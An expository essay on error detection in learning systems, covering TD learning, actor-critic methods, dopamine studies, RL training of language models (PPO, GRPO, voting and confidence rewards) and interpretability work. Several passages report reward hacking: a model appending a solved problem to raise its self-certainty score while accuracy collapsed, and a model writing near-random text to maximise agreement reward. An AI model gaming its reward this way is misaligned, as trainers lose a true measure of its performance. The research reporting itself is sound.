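| DQN in training | Yes | Yes, the TD error |
| DQN after training, with its weights frozen | Yes | No |
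| Learner that chooses among slot machines | Generally no | Often, by subtracting its estimate from the payout |
| Learner that averages the total rewards of whole episodes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Network trained to copy a reinforcement learner's actions | No | No |

The slot-machine learner can register that a machine has paid less than it predicted, but Butlin says it is generally not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next. He still counts frozen DQN as an agent because its outputs result from the right history of learning, but it no longer subtracts one estimate from another. If someone changes the game's rules, it may lose repeatedly without registering that its estimates are wrong.

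Butlin denies that the network that copies DQN is an agent, even though it behaves exactly as DQN does, because its training was never sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Someone who judges agency by present behaviour will find this hard to accept. Error detection depends less on history than on whether the system computes and uses the error now, and neither the copy nor frozen DQN does so.

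### Actor and critic

DQN uses the same value estimates to predict reward and to choose actions. Other reinforcement learners divide these jobs between a critic, which estimates value, and an actor, which is the policy. The critic's TD error updates both.

Suppose the actor can go left or right from state A and has a preference of 0 for each, so it chooses each with probability 0.5. It goes right and reaches B, and the critic computes the error of 0.22. A common rule raises the preference for the chosen action by the learning rate times the error times one minus the action's probability, which here is 0.1 × 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.011. With two equally likely actions, the preference for going left falls by the same amount. The probability of going right rises to about 0.506. An error of −0.8 would have lowered it to 0.48.

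The actor's preferences are not predictions. Only the difference between them affects its behaviour, so adding 1,000 to both would not change what it does. No outcome can therefore show that a preference of 0.011 was false, whereas the critic's estimate of 0.5 for state A can turn out too high or too low. Taken alone, the policy contains no prediction that an outcome could contradict, so it has no error of its own to detect. It can only make choices that turn out badly, and the critic's error corrects it by changing its parameters. The policy is then like the sleeping pupil, except that another part of the same agent does the technician's work.

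The actor and critic correspond to the generating and testing parts in Bickhard and Campbell's footnote. Together they form a system that detects errors in its predictions and uses them to change what it does. Someone who says "the policy notices its mistakes" is crediting the actor alone with something that only the actor and critic can do together.

The critic's errors also don't match the actor's mistakes exactly. If leaving B brings a reward on 80% of visits, an unrewarded visit gives an error of −0.8 even if the actor chose the best action available, and that action becomes less likely. In the run that ended without reward, the earlier error of +0.22 had already made going right more likely. Over many trials these misdirected changes tend to cancel, provided the critic's estimates are reasonably accurate. If the estimates are inaccurate, the actor may learn to head for states that the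 critic overvalues.

Engineers often discard the critic after training, because the policy can choose actions without it. The deployed system then keeps the skill but has neither the predictions nor the means of testing them. If the actor and critic share part of a network, some of the weights shaped by the critic's errors stay in use, but the system no longer calculates those errors. Some methods for training language models don't use a critic at all.

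### Dopamine and prediction errors in animals

Animals seem to compute something very like a TD error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea from experiments on animal learning to the algorithms that Sutton and Barto developed in the 1980s, and then to studies of the brain. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported recordings from macaques' dopamine neurons, which lie deep in the brain and release the chemical messenger dopamine. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more when an unexpected reward arrived, or when a cue appeared that predicted one. Their firing didn't change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it dropped when an expected reward failed to come.

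The formula gives the same pattern for a reward of 1 with no discounting. Before the animal has learned anything, its estimate is 0, so the reward gives an error of 1. Once the cue has acquired a value of 1, the cue produces an error of 1 when it appears, because nothing predicted it. The reward then gives an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and omitting it gives 0 − 1 = −1.

The drop in firing after an omitted reward is the most telling result about whose error it is. Nothing reaches the animal's senses at that moment that could cause the drop, so the neurons' response must depend on something in the animal that anticipated a reward then. The comparison therefore takes place within the animal.

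Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue added to the first, because it already expects the food. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons with light, the rats learned about the added cue. Other researchers briefly inhibited the neurons and found effects like those of a negative prediction error. As in the laser experiments on climbing fibres, the experimenters supplied a signal that the animals' own processes used.

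The dopamine signal only partly matches the TD error. Dopamine neurons differ from one another, and the signal resembles a TD error most clearly in a pathway to the ventral striatum. Even there, dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a fully expected reward, although the standard model predicts no error. Theorists can explain this rise by assuming that value increases more and more steeply near the goal. Dopamine neurons can respond when an animal gets a different kind of reward than it expected, even if the size is similar, and a single value estimate would not capture that difference. Dopamine also contributes to learning without reward.

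Dudhabhate and Costa consider several rivals to the TD account of dopamine. Dopamine may signal how noticeable an event is, what caused a reward, or errors in predicting features other than value. They give most attention to the last possibility, which Costa's own experiments support. It would make the animal signal more like the error signal of the learner with a model, which can register that the wrong state followed an action. They expect researchers either to revise the TD account substantially or to abandon it.

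The causal account is the greatest challenge to reading dopamine as error detection. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes a model called ANCCR, in which an animal looks back from a reward to find which earlier event caused it, and dopamine conveys the strength of a causal association. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* offers evidence for this model. Dopamine responses to the cue emerged after about 25 trials in which the reward was omitted, but the drop in dopamine at the omission appeared only after about 107 such trials. In the standard TD model, the two should develop together, or the drop should come first. The paper acknowledges that a modified TD model, in which animals learn a reward's connection with the cue before they learn its timing, might also explain the delay.

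Researchers also disagree about why extra rewards weaken a cue's connection with reward. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken it more when they come without warning than when another cue precedes them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as alike, so that a reward after either cue helps preserve the connection. If the causal account is right, the dopamine signal is not itself a prediction error, but the late drop in dopamine when a reward is omitted still shows that the animal responds to the absence of an expected reward.

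Even a real prediction error can occur when nothing has gone wrong. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports a second signal in the tail of the striatum in mice learning to respond to different sounds. This signal concerns the mouse's movement, regardless of reward. It strengthens associations that the mouse repeats, but cannot by itself teach the mouse which response earns a reward. A mouse that makes an unusual movement after a sound and is rewarded has made no mistake by the standard of reward, but its movement can still produce an action prediction error.

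## Who computes the error when language models are trained by reinforcement

A TD learner computes an error in its own predictions. Some algorithms for training language models by reinforcement also include such predictions, but the ones most common in open research leave them out.

The language model is the policy, each token it writes is an action, and the text so far is the state. The harness gives the model a prompt, and the finished answer receives a reward. Before changing any weights, the harness subtracts a baseline, the expected reward for that prompt, to get the advantage. The weight update then makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

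Designers therefore choose a source for the reward and a source for the baseline, and they can combine the two fairly freely.

| Source | What it supplies | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Baseline | The text so far, and sometimes the right answer |
| Group average | Baseline | The rewards of several answers to the same prompt |
| Reward model | Reward | The finished answer, scored by a network trained on people's preferences |
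| Answer checker | Reward | A stored answer or a set of tests |
| Majority vote | Reward | The model's other answers |
| Confidence | Reward | The probabilities the model gave to possible tokens |

### A critic that predicts the reward

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes this critic as a separate network that makes a new estimate at each token.

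Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer to an arithmetic problem and 0 otherwise. The critic estimates 0.5 from the prompt alone and 0.8 after a correct first line of working. The second line contains a mistake, and the estimate drops to 0.2. The final answer is wrong and earns 0. Without discounting, the three TD errors are 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. The most negative error falls on the line with the mistake, and its size does not depend on the final reward.

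PPO's λ setting controls how much it relies on these intermediate estimates. When λ is 0, the advantage of each step is its own TD error. When λ is 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the estimate before the step. This gives −0.5, −0.8 and −0.2, which penalises the sound first line too. Wei and colleagues tested values in between. At the first token of a long answer, the weight on the actual outcome ranged from almost zero to about half across their settings.

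With any of these settings, the policy and critic together can detect errors in the critic's predictions. But the critic is a second network, typically the same size as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The language model that people later use is only one of the two networks involved in computing the error.

The critic may also receive information that the policy lacks. In the mathematics experiments of Wei and colleagues, it received the reference answer and a worked solution. Such a critic can still make its own errors about whether the policy will succeed. But its estimates draw on the same kind of stored target that supervised training uses to compute the error outside the network.

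### The average of a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, has no critic. The harness has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's reward, then usually divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread.

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantage of a correct answer is (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and that of a wrong answer is (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

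If all four answers earn the same reward, whether 1 or 0, none differs from the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even when it has failed every time. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the only remaining influence is a separate term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. A critic that had estimated 0.5 for the prompt would have been wrong by 0.5 on each of the four failures.

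In GRPO, an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. In a group of four, a correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 if the other three are wrong, and about 0.58 if two of them are also correct. The model wrote each answer without access to the others, so nothing it computed while writing could reflect the comparison. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it would penalize the correct first line of the arithmetic example as heavily as the mistake.

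A negative advantage doesn't imply a mistake. If a reward model scores four good answers at 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, subtracting the mean (0.8) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.1) gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

The group average could be considered a value estimate, since a mean of 0.5 estimates how often the model succeeds on that prompt. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity, and evidence that group averages generally cannot replace a critic in working out which step deserves the credit. For error detection, it matters more that the harness calculates the mean from the rewards after the answers are complete. Nothing in the system had predicted 0.5, so no prediction failed. GRPO identifies which attempts did worse than the others, and an attempt can do worse than the others without falling short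 of a prediction.

### Which methods are in use, and what remains after training

PPO used to be standard. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community has "largely abandoned critics" since GRPO produced strong results in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Researchers dropped critics to save memory and simplify their programs, and because many considered the critics' estimates unreliable. *S³-R1* (2026) lists three other algorithms that don't use a critic: DAPO, RLOO and GSPO.

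Researchers have recently begun using critics again. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few answers, and GRPO caught up when there were more. In mathematics, at about 1,000 answers per update, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic and matched the other versions. On longer tasks at a computer terminal, GRPO needed about 2,000 answers per update to match PPO. All of this is based on published research, and companies that keep their training methods private may do something else.

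Like other policies, a deployed language model can work without its critic, and a critic that needs the reference answer couldn't run on a new question from a user. Operators could keep an ordinary critic to rank several candidate answers, but they would then be deploying a second network alongside the model. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each answer with others in a group, but there is no group when a user gets only one answer.

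### Reward models and answer checkers

Neither baseline determines what counts as a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and engineers train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later move towards rewards that a program can verify. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one, or runs the language model's code on a set of tests.

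A reward model learns its standard from examples, but it is a separate network from the policy. The harness runs it on the finished text and passes its score to the update. A low score is the reward model's assessment, which the policy had no part in computing.

Reinforcement training with an answer checker resembles supervised training in that the harness holds the right answer, but the update uses less of the information in that answer. If the model writes that seven times eight is 54, the checker gives a 0, and the optimiser makes 54 less likely without using the number 56. The model has to produce 56 itself before training can make it more likely.

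Like a supervised loss, the checker measures agreement with stored answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from two open families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, by replacing some stored answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. A Llama model trained on mathematics gained reward at nearly the same rate however many stored answers were false, but its test results suffered once half or more were false. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% false answers. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to stronger earlier training in those subjects. This suggests that a model can improve despite false stored answers because of what it learned earlier, so its improvement is not evidence that the training process detected them.

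The checker also examines only the final answer, so it does not count errors in the reasoning. The reasoning did not support many of the Llama model's correct answers, according to another language model used as a judge, but those answers still earned the full reward.

### Answers that vote on one another

Some researchers have removed the stored answer too. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took questions from the tests themselves, without their answers. They had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most frequent final answer as correct. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched that one and 0 if it didn't. They then used GRPO to train the model on half of the answers.

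The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on one mathematics test also improved results on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. But its accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

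A smaller Qwen model was trained on labels set by majority vote among its own answers. After training, a single answer from the model scored more than 20 percentage points higher than a majority vote over 16 answers had scored before training. One reason is that the harness takes a new vote at each step, so the labels can improve as the model does.

More surprisingly, the method worked where the vote was usually wrong. On the AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions at first, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, so most of them correctly got a 0.

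Even with that percentage of rewards correct, training can make a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the right answer is 7, and a model answers ten times, giving 3 twice and eight other wrong numbers once each. The majority answer is 3, so the two 3s incorrectly get a reward of 1 and the other eight answers correctly get 0. The group's mean reward is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.4, so the two incorrect rewards produce advantages of +2, while the eight correct ones produce −0.5. The update therefore makes 3 more likely. A checker with the right answer would have given all ten a 0, and the update would have left the model unchanged.

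Zuo and colleagues print the reward function as a short program. It extracts the final answers, counts them, finds the most common and compares each answer with it. The model supplies all the answers, but the program counts and compares them outside the model, as a loss function would. The model writes each answer without access to the vote. Replacing a stored label with a majority vote therefore doesn't move the computation of the error into the network.

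### Confidence as a reward

Zhao and colleagues take the reward more directly from the network. Their method, Intuitor, rewards the model for being confident in its own answers. At each token, the harness measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely. It averages this distance over the answer, and GRPO uses the result, called self-certainty, in place of the usual reward.

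With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give

½ ln(0.5/0.9) + ½ ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The result is the same whichever token has the 0.9. Nothing in the formula refers to a right answer, so the method can work only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with its own confidence, or self-certainty, as the reward. The model generated seven answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for ordinary GRPO with stored answers. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while ordinary GRPO slightly lowered it. Self-certainty also distinguished the model's correct answers from its wrong ones better after this training than after ordinary GRPO.

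In a variant of the experiment, a fixed copy of the original model measured the confidence. After about 100 updates, the model being trained began to add an already solved problem to the end of its answers. This raised the score, and accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues saw no such exploitation when the confidence was computed from the probabilities of the model being trained.

The probabilities come from the forward pass, so the network supplies more here than in a vote. Still, the harness averages them, compares the answers in a group and changes the weights. The model could compute the same probabilities even if nobody used them as a reward.

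### Rising agreement and falling accuracy

Longer training shows that the majority vote rewards agreement among a model's answers, whether or not they are correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the vote to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training. On the hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

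The reward measures how well the model's answers agree with each other. Shafayat and colleagues note that a model can therefore earn the highest possible score by giving an identical response to every prompt.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain mathematically why agreement grows. Let p be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer. If the harness kept the reward fixed and trained the model as far as it would go, the new probability would be

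p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the model's current behaviour. If β is 1 and p is 0.4, the new probability is about 0.64, and another round brings it to about 0.83. Real training covers only part of this distance in each step. But the formula contains no term for whether the majority answer is true, so a wrong answer grows exactly as a right one does.

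He and colleagues then compared five rewards of this kind on a small Qwen model, including the vote and self-certainty. All five helped at first and did harm later. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty produced repetitive ones. Performance declined more slowly with the vote and self-certainty. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

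The model was also trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident answers. In 22 cases, its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more certain of it. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. Training on six other problems, where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, still led the model to solve two problems it had previously failed. Improved accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the training process detected the errors it removed.

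Studies of self-certainty have produced conflicting results. Zhao and colleagues report stable training and success with both Llama and Qwen models, whereas Rahman and colleagues saw performance collapse in every setting they tried. Rahman's group emphasises prolonged training, so run length may explain some of the difference. In their experiments, the majority vote improved only models with extra training in mathematics.

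Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems. Training also stayed stable, with about equally good results, when they took the votes from a fixed copy of the original model. They also tried stopping training at peak accuracy, which they found using a small set of problems with known answers. They could not have found the peak from the reward, because it kept rising after accuracy began to fall.

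### What disagreement can reveal

A majority vote contains some information about error. If a problem has one right answer and the model gives both 12 and 15, the model and the harness together can detect the inconsistency without a stored label, as the controller with two speed indicators can.

The vote also counts the less common answer as wrong. This is justified only where the model's most common answers are usually right, which voting cannot show. A model with a systematic misunderstanding may give the same wrong answer 60 times out of 64. The vote then rewards those 60 answers and penalises any correct ones among the other four.

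Training also removes the disagreement it depends on. Once all the answers to a prompt are the same, each earns a reward of 1, every advantage is 0, and the prompt provides no learning signal for GRPO. This happens whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

Something other than the model's answers has to distinguish these two cases. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes wrong answers that gain votes from round to round and shows that a check with an outside tool can overturn them. He et al. likewise expect more from compilers and proof checkers than from any measure of the model's confidence. A program that fails to run will fail however many times the model answers that it works.

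## Errors that a network computes in its own forward pass

When rewards are based on voting or confidence, the harness makes the comparison. But training determines what the forward pass computes, so a network trained with an external loss might learn to compute its own errors, distinct from the training loss. It would calculate them from its inputs and its own activity, and could do so after training, without the harness.

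A claim that a network computes errors in its own forward pass must meet three conditions. The forward pass must compare an expectation with what followed. The result must change later processing, as when a self-driving car stops because its comparator finds a mismatch. The comparison must also be needed to explain the facts. If a description without a comparison explains them equally well, "error" may only be the observer's word for what happened.

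### The next token as a check on the last prediction

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers and use an operation called attention to draw on earlier parts of the text. For each token, a layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes the stored keys and values as a memory that grows with every token.

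With this memory, a network could check its own predictions. Suppose again that it reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.2. If the text continues with "all", that token becomes the next input, and attention can reach some of the activity that led to the 0.2. Some part of the network could then subtract the expected value, 0.2, from the actual value, 1, and pass on the result, 0.8. The harness computes the same number with the opposite sign, −0.8. But the network would not need a harness to compute its 0.8, so a deployed model could also do this while reading a user's message.

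Each layer of the network can read only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens. The final probabilities come after the last layer, so no layer can read them when the network processes later tokens. The upper layers can read a nearly finished version of the prediction, but a comparison made there can affect only the few layers above it, unless it changes which token the model outputs.

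Training could still favour such a comparison. The loss on later tokens depends partly on activity at earlier ones, so the backward pass also adjusts the weights that produce that activity. If registering an unexpected word helped the network predict the words after it, training could strengthen whatever registers it.

However, the network may not need to compare its earlier prediction with the word that arrived. The words "thanks for all" are good evidence that the text is quoting the title of a Douglas Adams novel, whatever the network had expected before "all". The network computed its earlier prediction from tokens it can still use, so it could in principle work out from the text anything that a comparison would reveal. Good predictions after a surprising word are therefore no evidence that the network made a comparison. Researchers have to look at the network's internal activity to find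 one.

Whether a surprising token is evidence of a poor prediction also depends on who wrote the text. When a model generates text, the next token is usually drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.2 should appear one time in five, so its appearance does not show that the prediction was wrong. A surprising word from a user is better evidence of a poor prediction, though one surprise shows little, just as one unrewarded visit does not refute a value estimate of 0.8.

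### Signals that resemble TD errors

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) investigated whether next-token training had produced activity like a TD error in Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 blocks of layers.

Llama first played a game described in its prompt. In each round, it chose left or right, which took it to an apple or an orange, and then chose left or right again to receive points. Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, and the researchers chose at random in the first seven. Llama often found the best sequence even though its weights never changed. A smaller version with 8 billion weights stayed near chance. Q-learning, a standard method that revises action values by TD errors, fitted the larger model's choices better than a version that considers only the immediate reward did.

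Each block passes on 8,192 numbers, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild this activity from a small number of active features. They compared these features with the TD errors of their own Q-learning program on the same game. The best-matching feature, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors, so about a third of the variation in one can be predicted from the other.

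The feature was the best match out of thousands, so some of the match could be luck. But when the researchers set it to zero before each choice, Llama scored significantly worse and behaved less like a Q-learner. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation with the TD error in the same block did not make Llama's behaviour less like Q-learning. This control is fairly weak, because that feature may have had little to do with the game.

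In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning programs navigating a 25-square grid. Replacing the rewards in the prompt with random ones made its predictions of the same moves less accurate, so it was not relying on the moves alone. Removing four features with correlations of at least 0.75 clearly reduced its accuracy, whereas removing control features from the same blocks had little effect.

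The third task is closest to the next-token case because it had no rewards. Fifteen words stood for places in three groups of five, and each place had four neighbours. Llama read a random walk of 401 words and predicted each next word. It was right 24.3% of the time, and the best possible score was 25%.

Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with two possible error signals. One was surprise, which they computed from how rarely each word had followed the current one. The other was the TD error of a learner that predicts how often each word will come up in the near future, with later appearances counting for less. This learner revises its predictions when a word appears, much as a value learner does when it receives a reward. The best features had an average correlation of 0.60 with the TD error but only 0.18 with surprise.

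This is some evidence that Llama compares longer-term expectations, but little evidence that it checks each token against the probability it had just given that token. It does not rule out such a check, since the surprise measure came from counts of the transitions rather than Llama's own probabilities. When the researchers removed the feature that best matched the TD error, in block 64, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. Features that matched the TD error soon reappeared in later blocks, so the network probably carried similar information elsewhere.

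The game is also closer to Bickhard and Campbell's idea of error than the other two tasks are, because Llama's choice affected the fruit and points it read about next. The text in the grid and word tasks would have been the same whatever Llama predicted.

### Readings and interventions

A critic can object that these error signals exist only in the researchers' interpretation. The width of tree rings, for example, might correlate with how far each summer's rain fell short of the spring forecast, because trees grow less in dry years, but the forecast has no effect on the trees. Similarly, a feature can correlate with the TD errors that a researcher's program computes even if the network never subtracts one estimate from another.

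This objection is stronger against Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou's *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026). They divided a model's solutions into paragraphs and had the model continue many times from the end of each one, to estimate its chance of reaching the right answer. If the chance fell from 0.8 to 0.2 over a paragraph, they recorded a TD error of −0.6. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict these errors from the model's activity. A small fraction of the model's neurons was enough for the prediction, and they called these "dopamine neurons". But the model had no access to the other continuations while writing its solution. Its activity may have reflected only a wrong step in the paragraph, and the probe may have learned to convert that activity into −0.6.

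Xu and colleagues found "value neurons" in a similar way, with a probe that predicted whether the final answer would be right. They then switched off 1% of the neurons in one layer of a Qwen model. When these were value neurons, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average over four layers. Accuracy was 74.6% when the neurons were chosen at random and 76.4% when a probe had selected them for predicting the next token. It was 71.6% and 65.8% when two other methods selected them by general importance. Switching off the value neurons in one layer made little difference to how well the model recalled facts.

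Such experiments answer part of the objection. If changing a signal changes what the network does next, the network uses the activity that carries the signal, whereas rewriting the climatologist's notes would not affect the tree. However, the experiments don't show what the network uses that activity for. Cutting a car's fuel line stops the car, but that doesn't make the fuel an error signal. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, noting, for example, that the neurons they selected may overlap with those whose activity is unusually large, and that removing these could damage the network generally.

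A signal can also resemble an error and affect behaviour without resulting from a comparison. Early in Llama's game, when a learner still expects little, a large reward produces a large TD error. A feature that copied the number of points would then correlate with the TD error, and removing it would make learning harder. Once the learner expects 9 points and gets 9, the TD error is zero, but the copied reward is still 9.

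Demircan and colleagues have some evidence against the explanation that the feature just copies the reward. In two versions of the game, the rewards or the results of the choices changed halfway through a run. In the example runs they show, the feature jumped at unexpected rewards and also when Llama reached an unexpected fruit, which brought no points.

A stronger test would change the expectation and the outcome separately and check whether the signal follows the difference between them. It would also raise and lower the signal artificially. If the signal works as an error, raising it after an action should make the network value that action more, just as activating climbing fibres with a laser taught mice to blink. Demircan and colleagues forced the feature in the game to a negative value, and later activity then matched both the action values and the TD errors less well. But they do not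 report a fall in the value of the last action, which a negative error should cause. The features in their autoencoders never go below zero on their own, so the change also put Llama in a state it would not normally enter.

### Gradient descent on examples in the prompt

Worked examples in a prompt often improve a model's answers. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that the forward pass itself carries out gradient descent on such examples. If so, the network would compute an error for each example, using the answer in the prompt as the target.

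Their construction uses linear attention, a simplified form that leaves out the softmax function. Suppose that a prompt gives the answer 3 for the input 1 and the answer 6 for the input 2, and asks for the answer to 4. The rule is to multiply by 3. A learner that starts with a weight of 0 and takes one gradient step, with a learning rate of 0.2 averaged over the two examples, gets a weight of

0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5,

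so its answer to 4 is 6. An attention layer can compute the same 6 directly. It multiplies each answer in the prompt by the product of its input and the new input, adds up the results and scales the total: 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 6.

This first step does not require comparing predictions with answers. With a weight of 0, the learner predicts 0 for both examples, so each error is the same size as the answer. One can call the calculation a gradient step or a weighted sum, and nothing in the network determines which description is correct.

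The descriptions differ from the second step on. In the construction, the first layer also subtracts from each answer in the prompt the part that the new weight already accounts for, and the next layer works on the remainder.

| | At the start | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error for input 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Remaining error for input 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
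| Answer to input 4 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The 1.5 and the 3 are real differences between a target and a prediction. The network holds them in its activity and uses them in the next layer, so this construction passes the tests for an error of the network's own. The network's stored weights stay the same throughout, and the weight of 1.5 is not one of them.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained networks to see whether they would learn this solution. Each prompt contained 10 examples of a new, randomly chosen linear rule, and each input had 10 numbers. A single trained layer of linear attention performed exactly as well as one step of gradient descent, and its weights nearly matched the construction. A single layer takes only the first step, where the error is not needed, so the relevant evidence comes from deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues reported that these also behaved much like repeated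 gradient descent and sometimes did better by correcting for the curvature of the loss. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of how larger transformers learn from examples.

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that the claim that in-context learning works by gradient descent is too strong for real language models. It cites their sensitivity to the order of the examples as evidence. Order should not affect a gradient step on a set of examples, because the step adds up their contributions.

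*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, one that accounts for how quickly the slope of the loss changes. In the example with two answers, this method divides 15, the sum of the products of inputs and answers, by 5, the sum of the squared inputs. It reaches the correct weight of 3 in one step from 0 without computing a remaining error. With many weights it may need several steps, but none of them has to include a check against the examples. A network can therefore learn a rule exactly from its prompt without detecting any mistake.

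Later work has extended the original idea without settling this point. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with ordinary attention may classify examples by a form of gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes results in which each layer in a stack of attention layers can perform one gradient step. *Learning without training* (2025) describes the effect of a prompt as an implicit weight update.

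An implicit update is weak evidence that a network has computed an error. If the toy network has a weight of 0.5 and receives the input 2, its output is 1. If something in the context adds another 1, the output is 2, as though the weight had risen to 1. This can be described as an implicit update of 0.5 whether or not the extra 1 came from a comparison. To find out whether a language model uses errors on its prompt, researchers would have to find the remaining errors in its activity and change them, as in the experiments with Llama.

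### A memory that changes during use

Some newer architectures have the comparison built in, so nobody has to search for it. The best-known example is Titans, a family of models from Google Research. A Titans model combines attention over a limited stretch of text with a long-term memory, which is a small neural network inside the larger one. The memory's weights keep changing as the model processes text.

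For each token, the model computes a key and a value. The memory predicts the value from the key, and the model computes an inner loss, the squared difference between the predicted and actual values. It then updates the memory's weights by gradient descent on this loss. To retrieve something, the model runs the memory on a query without changing the weights.

Suppose the memory has a single weight of 0.5, the key is 2 and the value is 3. The memory returns 1, so the inner loss is (1 − 3)² = 4 and its derivative is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9. The harness computed the same change in the toy network's first training step, but here the network computes it during its forward pass and uses the updated memory for the next tokens.

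Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", because people remember events better if the events violate their expectations. They found that a memory using only the surprise of the current token could miss important information that follows a very surprising one, so they also carry over part of the previous change as "past surprise". A forgetting step first shrinks the old weights. If a second token has the same key and value, the memory returns 1.8 and the new surprise alone would add 0.24. If the model carries over half of the previous change and forgets 10% of the old weight, the result is

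0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.24 = 1.25.

The surprise measures the memory's error in mapping a token's key to its value, not the model's error in predicting the next token. The model computes both the key and the value from the same token, so surprise could be high for a quite predictable word or low for an unexpected one. The size of the gradient also depends on the key, just as the toy network's derivative depended on its input.

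The memory alone is like the sleeping pupil, but the process that adjusts its weights is part of the same network and runs in the same forward pass. The larger network therefore detects a mismatch between its memory's output and a value it computed itself, and uses that mismatch to change how it processes later text. The change carried over from earlier updates also keeps a trace of recent errors, as in some optimisers.

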